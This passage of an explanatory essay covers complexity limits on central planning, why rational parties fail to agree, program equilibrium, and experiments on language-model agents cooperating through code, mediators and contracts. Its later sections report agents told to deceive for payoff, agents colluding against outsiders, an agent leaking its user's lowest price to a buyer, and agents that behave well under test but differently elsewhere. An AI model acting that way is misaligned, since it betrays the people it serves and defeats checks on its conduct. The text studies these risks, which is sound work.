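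In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that this is false, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave another. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the exponent in OpenAI's method grows like n × log log n / √(log n), which eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, but only when n is extremely large. With logarithms to base 2, and ignoring the constant that the formula leaves out, the multiplier on n is 0.97 for a million variables and still 0.66 for 10^30. Older methods already have a multiplier of about 0.39, so this result is unlikely to give planners faster software.

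The effect on the theory is larger, but uneven:

| Result | What it assumes | After the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| Finding k people who all know one another takes about as long as trying every group of k | Exponential Time Hypothesis | Loses its support |
| Getting close to the best equilibrium of a two-player game takes more than polynomial time (Braverman, Ko and Weinstein, 2015) | Exponential Time Hypothesis | Loses its support |
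| Getting close to any equilibrium of a two-player game takes more than polynomial time (Rubinstein, 2016) | A similar hypothesis about PPAD | Not directly affected |
| The best equilibrium is NP-hard to find | P differs from NP | Unchanged |
| Finding any exact equilibrium is PPAD-complete | PPAD has no fast method | Unchanged |
| The best joint plan for agents with separate views has no polynomial-time method | Nothing unproved | Unchanged |

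A result that loses its support may still be true. If 3-SAT turns out to need nearly as much time as the new method takes, slightly weaker versions of the results in the first two rows would still hold. The new method doesn't affect the result that elections under Nanson's rule are hard to manipulate, because that is an NP-hardness result.

Nobody knows whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. If P equalled NP, equilibria would become easy to find in theory. The lifeguards' problem would still be hard, because it is NEXP-complete and mathematicians have proved that no polynomial-time method can solve such problems.

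### Doing without the optimum

Shalizi suggests a crude way to avoid the thousand-year calculation. If the 12 billion quantities are split into 1,000 separate problems of 12 million, 1,000 computers can solve them all in a second. Each problem is solved without regard to the others, so the resulting plans will sometimes need the same steel. He describes each computer as now very like a firm, with prices carrying the limited information that lets its plan take some account of the rest.

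Trading in pairs can also be quicker than central calculation. Shalizi cites Robert Axtell's result that pairwise exchange gets close to an equilibrium in time that grows as n², where n is the size of the economy. Making the economy a thousand times larger then takes a million times as much work, compared with 32 billion times as much for the central plan. The drawback is that the outcome depends on who happened to meet whom.

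A shared signal can also make equilibria easier to find. At a crossroads with a traffic light, no driver gains by ignoring the light if the others obey it. When a game is small enough to list every outcome, linear programming can find the best signal of this kind in polynomial time, even though finding the best equilibrium without a signal is NP-hard.

Hayek thought it remarkable that when tin becomes scarce, people who know nothing about the cause "move in the right direction", but he never claimed that markets find the optimum. Large firms get by in a similar way. They plan internally, often for hundreds of thousands of employees, and adjust when sales or stock levels differ from the plan.

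Each of these shortcuts still requires choosing a measure. A market responds to what people want only as far as they can pay, so a rich person's whim can outweigh a poor person's hunger. Shalizi therefore sees a fairly equal distribution of money as a complement to markets, and McAllester suggests that purchases would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income.

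## Agents that can make binding or checkable promises

Prices and traffic lights can coordinate people who never speak to one another, but many problems need an explicit agreement. Neighbours, companies and governments often fail to reach deals that would benefit everyone involved. If more capable AI agents removed the causes of these failures, they would make coordination easier.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi asks whether competition could push the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Farming may have spread this way. Early farmers were worse fed and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Strong cooperation between independent powers could prevent this. Drawing on the political scientist James Fearon, Assadi describes how private information and the inability to commit can obstruct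 such cooperation even if everyone is rational.

### Why rational parties fail to agree

Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100. A war would cost each of them 10, and the stronger country has a 60% chance of winning. Fighting is worth 50 to the stronger country (60 − 10) and 30 to the weaker one (40 − 10), so both would prefer any peaceful split that gives the stronger country between 50 and 70.

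Now suppose the stronger country has a secret weapon and knows that its real chance of winning is 85%. It will insist on at least 75, but the weaker country still thinks that chance is 60% and will offer at most 70. They fight, although a split would have been better for both. Revealing the weapon might prevent the war, but it might also help the weaker country prepare a defence.

Commitment is a problem even when nobody has secrets. Once a stronger country controls 60% of the territory, it is stronger still and may demand the rest, so the weaker country may prefer to fight now.

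Advanced AI could help with both problems. Cryptographers already have zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing anything else. Assadi suggests such methods might one day let countries release only the facts that matter for a negotiation. For example, the United States might prove that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack without revealing information that would make its weapons easier to destroy. AI decision-makers might also be able to share more about their intentions than people can.

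The parties could make promises binding by putting money in escrow, where a third party or a program holds it and pays it out if someone breaks the agreement. They could also jointly build "treaty bots", autonomous robots that would enforce an agreement. In this argument, capable AI helps because it could build and run such tools, even if it is no more generous than people.

### Programs that read each other

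The prisoner's dilemma is a social dilemma for two players, who each choose to cooperate or defect. These are common payoffs, with Kim's first:

| | Lee cooperates | Lee defects |
|---|---|---|
| Kim cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Kim defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Kim and Lee each do better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1. Escrow would solve this. Defecting against a cooperator gains 2, so a deposit of more than 2 removes the temptation if defectors always lose it. If only half of defections are detected, the deposit has to exceed 4.

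In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a version without deposits. Each player submits a program that receives the other program's code and then chooses a move. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player can gain by submitting a different one.

Suppose Kim and Lee both submit this program: "If the other program's code is identical to mine, cooperate; otherwise defect." Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. If Kim switches to any other program, Lee's program defects and Kim gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore stable, even in a single round. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so open code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

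Exact matching is fragile because an extra space in one program makes both defect. Two companies that independently wrote equally cooperative programs would almost certainly fail to match.

A program called DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") avoids this. It searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. It can therefore cooperate with programs very different from itself, and no program can exploit it as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

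Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if the maximum proof length is large enough. Each copy seems to need a proof that the other will find a proof, and so on forever, but Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, shows that this endless chain isn't needed. The theorem says that if a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Here, the statement is "DupocBot cooperates with its copy". If a proof of it exists, DupocBot finds the proof and cooperates, so the statement is true. The theorem then implies that a proof does exist, so both copies cooperate.

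Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, show that such programs often behave in unexpected ways. They left open what happens when DupocBot plays CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settled this case for their proof system. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, so the two must make opposite choices. No opponent can exploit DupocBot, so it must be the one that defects. DupocBot gets 5 and CupodBot gets 0, although each would cooperate with some opponents.

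A program can also simulate its opponent instead of proving things about it, but two programs that simulate each other may never stop. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld published a solution in which a program cooperates without simulating its opponent in a small share of cases. Suppose a program does this 5% of the time, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after 20 steps on average, when one of the simulated programs cooperates without running another simulation. All the others then copy that cooperation. An opponent that always defects gets 5 in 5% of games and 1 in the rest, for an average of 1.2, which is far less than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation.

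These methods have been hard to use on ordinary programs. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes an open 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code. The top three finishers ignored their opponents' code and played randomly.

### Language models as readers and writers of strategies

A rougher method is to have a language model read the other program and predict what it will do. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested this on 239 programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models predicted whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88.0% of the time when the code had no comments or informative class names, and 84.2% when random strings replaced all the names.

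Judging programs correctly 88% of the time would be enough to support cooperation in Kim and Lee's game. At that accuracy, two players who each cooperate only with programs they judge to be cooperative would get an average payoff of 2.87, while a player who switched to open defection would average 1.48. But the 239 programs came from a research library, and there is no sign that their writers were trying to fool a reader. A disguised defector would earn more than 2.87 if readers caught it less than about 53% of the time.

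Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had Kimi K2, an open model, write programs for ten matches in a row. After each match, each agent could read its opponent's program and revise its own. Some agents had instructions to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive when it helped. Deceptive agents took a moderate amount of payoff from cooperative ones but did not earn substantially more than their opponents.

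The researchers then modelled a population in which successful types spread. In the repeated dilemma, cooperative and deceptive types both produced stable outcomes. In a more complex coin-collecting game, agents that simply maximised their payoffs displaced both types.

The programs relied less on reading each other's code as the matches went on. In the repeated dilemma, they moved towards simple rules like tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Much of the cooperation therefore probably came from repetition, which can produce it even when players can't read each other's code.

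Glass replaced the code with short documents in plain English. One player has 60 units and either shares them equally or takes them all, after seeing the other player's document. Claude Opus 4.6 reads both documents and applies the first player's rule. Glass tried nine strategies in every combination, including these:

| Strategy | Rule | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share with anyone who would share with you | 59.1 |
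| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperators, but not with those who share with everyone | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | Treat others as they would treat someone who always shares | 57.7 |
| Generous | Always share | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Always take | 40.4 |

Players shared in 55 of the 81 pairings, and in 54 of the 64 that did not involve Selfish. The payoffs favoured sharing because Glass assumed that money matters less the more one has. Sharing lowered the giver's payoff by 0.68 and raised the receiver's by 3.43.

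Claude's role also affected the results. When two Mirrors meet, their rule allows both sharing and taking, and Claude chose sharing. Claude also applied each document as written, so no player could publish a friendly document and then act differently. The experiment shows what agents could gain from binding promises, but it assumes a way to make them binding.

### Mediators and contracts

Agents can also have a third party enforce their agreements. Suppose Kim and Lee agree that if one defects while the other cooperates, the defector must pay the cooperator 3. Cooperating then earns 3 whatever the other player does, and defecting earns 2 or 1, so both cooperate.

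*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested such contracts in four social dilemmas, using six models instructed to maximise their own points. It also tested mediators, which play on behalf of anyone who delegates to them, following a rule announced in advance. For example, a mediator might cooperate only if everyone delegates to it. The agents themselves proposed the contracts and mediators and voted on which to use. In the table, 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

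| Arrangement | Average payoff | After more successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| New partners each round, with records of past play | 23–32% | Not measured |
| Same partners each round | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

This is the best experimental evidence for the optimistic case. Without any arrangement, the newer models almost always defected, whereas GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. With a mediator, the Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 agents earned 76–87% of the cooperative payoff, and GPT-4o earned 24%. So the models that cooperated least on their own were among the best at using an institution that rewarded cooperation. However, the models differ in training as well as capability, so capability may not explain the difference, and the experiment enforced every contract perfectly.

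### Cheap bargaining

A contract is useful only if it is worth more than it costs to negotiate. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and its neighbours could reach a deal without regulation. Bargaining is usually expensive and difficult because someone has to find everybody affected, agree terms with them and enforce the result. Economists call the costs of doing this transaction costs. *The Coasean Singularity?* predicts that AI agents will reduce them dramatically, and Obadia (2026) writes in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA that AI is already making them collapse.

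In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier imagines a world where everyone has an agent that knows their preferences and negotiates for them. (Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.) If a child has asthma, the family's agent sets a high price for diesel lorries to use the street, and each lorry's agent decides whether to pay or take another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach hospital, all the agents drop their prices. The agents would use the local knowledge that Hayek thought no planner could collect.

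Copyright is a more immediate application. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026) report in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* that there were about 280 licensing deals between rights holders and AI companies by April 2026. They propose that agents negotiate access, credit and payment for creators and users, which could make small deals worthwhile. But they warn that such agents may miscoordinate, come into conflict or collude, and they want legal rules, technical protocols and human institutions to supervise them.

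Agents can fail to coordinate when many negotiations happen at once. Suppose a company needs licences from ten owners, and each owner's agent separately asks for 12% of the revenue. Each demand may be reasonable on its own, but together they come to 120%, so there is no deal and the owners get nothing. Faster bargaining won't help unless the agents can adjust their terms to one another.

Some people will also hold out for more. Krier imagines a developer who needs the consent of every homeowner on a street. Each owner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns these figures into one offer with a common price. Owners could sometimes gain by exaggerating, although Krier argues they would not. Suppose three owners would accept 10, 20 and 30, and the developer would pay each of them up to 50. The common price has to be at least 30. If the owner who would accept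 30 enters 45, the deal still goes through and all three receive 45. Krier also suggests taxing owners on the price they claim, which would discourage exaggeration.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that this difficulty is general. When a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation and can't be sure that a trade is worthwhile, no voluntary procedure without an outside subsidy can guarantee that every worthwhile trade happens. Even if bargaining is quick and easy, private information can therefore still prevent worthwhile trades.

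Stocker and Lehr (2025) point out in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* that an agent may serve the company that made it, a platform or advertisers as well as its user. A homeowner whose agent quietly passed their lowest price to the property developer trying to buy the house would be better off negotiating alone.

Prices also depend on how much money people can afford to turn down. If poorer families accept less money to put up with fumes, the lorries will use their streets. Krier replies that agents could instantly form 10,000 residents into a coalition that asks a single price, and that communities could settle fundamental questions by giving everyone an equal vote.

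### Unfair deals, threats and races to commit

Binding promises can stabilise unfair outcomes as well as fair ones. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, explain that programs that read each other's code can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what they could secure alone. For example, Kim's program might defect 60% of the time against a program that always cooperates, and every time against any other. If Lee's program always cooperates, Kim averages 4.2 points and Lee 1.2. Lee has no reason to switch, because any other program would earn Lee at most 1.

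This gives both players a reason to commit first. If Kim publishes the program and can't withdraw it, Lee has to choose between 1.2 and 1. If both publish such demands at the same moment, neither accepts the other's terms and both get 1. More capable agents might make this worse by committing faster, before they know what the other side has done.

Commitment also makes threats more credible. A blackmailer who would lose 1 by making the victim lose 10 may well be bluffing, but not if a program will carry out the threat automatically.

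Some strategies and models also did better than others in these experiments. When Glass simulated how successful strategies spread from 2,000 random starting mixes, Generous died out in about 80% of cases. In the other 20%, it survived because Chivalry punished strategies that exploited it. In the contract experiment, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114% of the cooperative payoff, compared with 56% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 45% for GPT-4o. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice to models that defected. They also warn that cooperation can harm outsiders, as when sellers collude.

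Lee could accept unfair offers only some of the time. If Lee accepts Kim's terms just under 62.5% of the time, Kim's expected payoff is slightly less than 3, and Kim would do better to offer equal cooperation. This works only if Kim knows Lee's policy before committing, so it helps if the players can read each other's programs before either becomes final. Contracts that require everyone's consent also make it harder to impose terms by moving first. In most of the games Tewolde and colleagues tested, at least one proposal won every agent's approval 70–90% of the time.

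### Checking what a neural network will do

Program equilibrium assumes that each side can read what the other will do, but today's most capable agents are neural networks. Lin and colleagues explain that publishing a network's weights would not help another network much in predicting its behaviour. A network may have billions of weights, and rearranging its internal units changes the list of weights without changing what the network does. A network would also have to be bigger than its opponent to read the opponent's weights, so two networks could not both read each other's.

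Testing behaviour is not enough either. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always change what its program does without changing what the other side observes, the stable outcomes are the same as in the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. The result applies to an agent that behaves well in every test but differently elsewhere. Partial information can still help. In their experiments, greater transparency let equilibria sustain more cooperation.

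Lin and colleagues suggest having language models write their strategies as ordinary code, which others can read. Their agents quickly found the best joint outcome in three simple games, but their performance was unstable in a food-gathering task. Players in the simple games always received equal payoffs, so they had no reason to deceive each other.

Readable code can also hide a trick. Assadi describes a 2015 contest to write a harmless-looking program for checking that a country was dismantling real nuclear warheads. The winning program could mistake an object with very little nuclear material for a warhead. A language that allows formal proofs might have prevented that trick, but people can still misunderstand what a proof guarantees. Assadi doubts that AI systems will necessarily coordinate easily, because future technology may favour deception over transparency.

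Deposits and contracts work without anyone having to understand the internals of an agent's network. Someone must be able to see what the agent did, and the penalty for cheating must exceed the gain. These conditions are much easier to meet for a payment or a delivery than for a promise not to build a weapon in secret. Deposits and contracts also need an enforcer that the parties can't overrule, and Krier acknowledges that people with political power cannot credibly promise not to exploit it.
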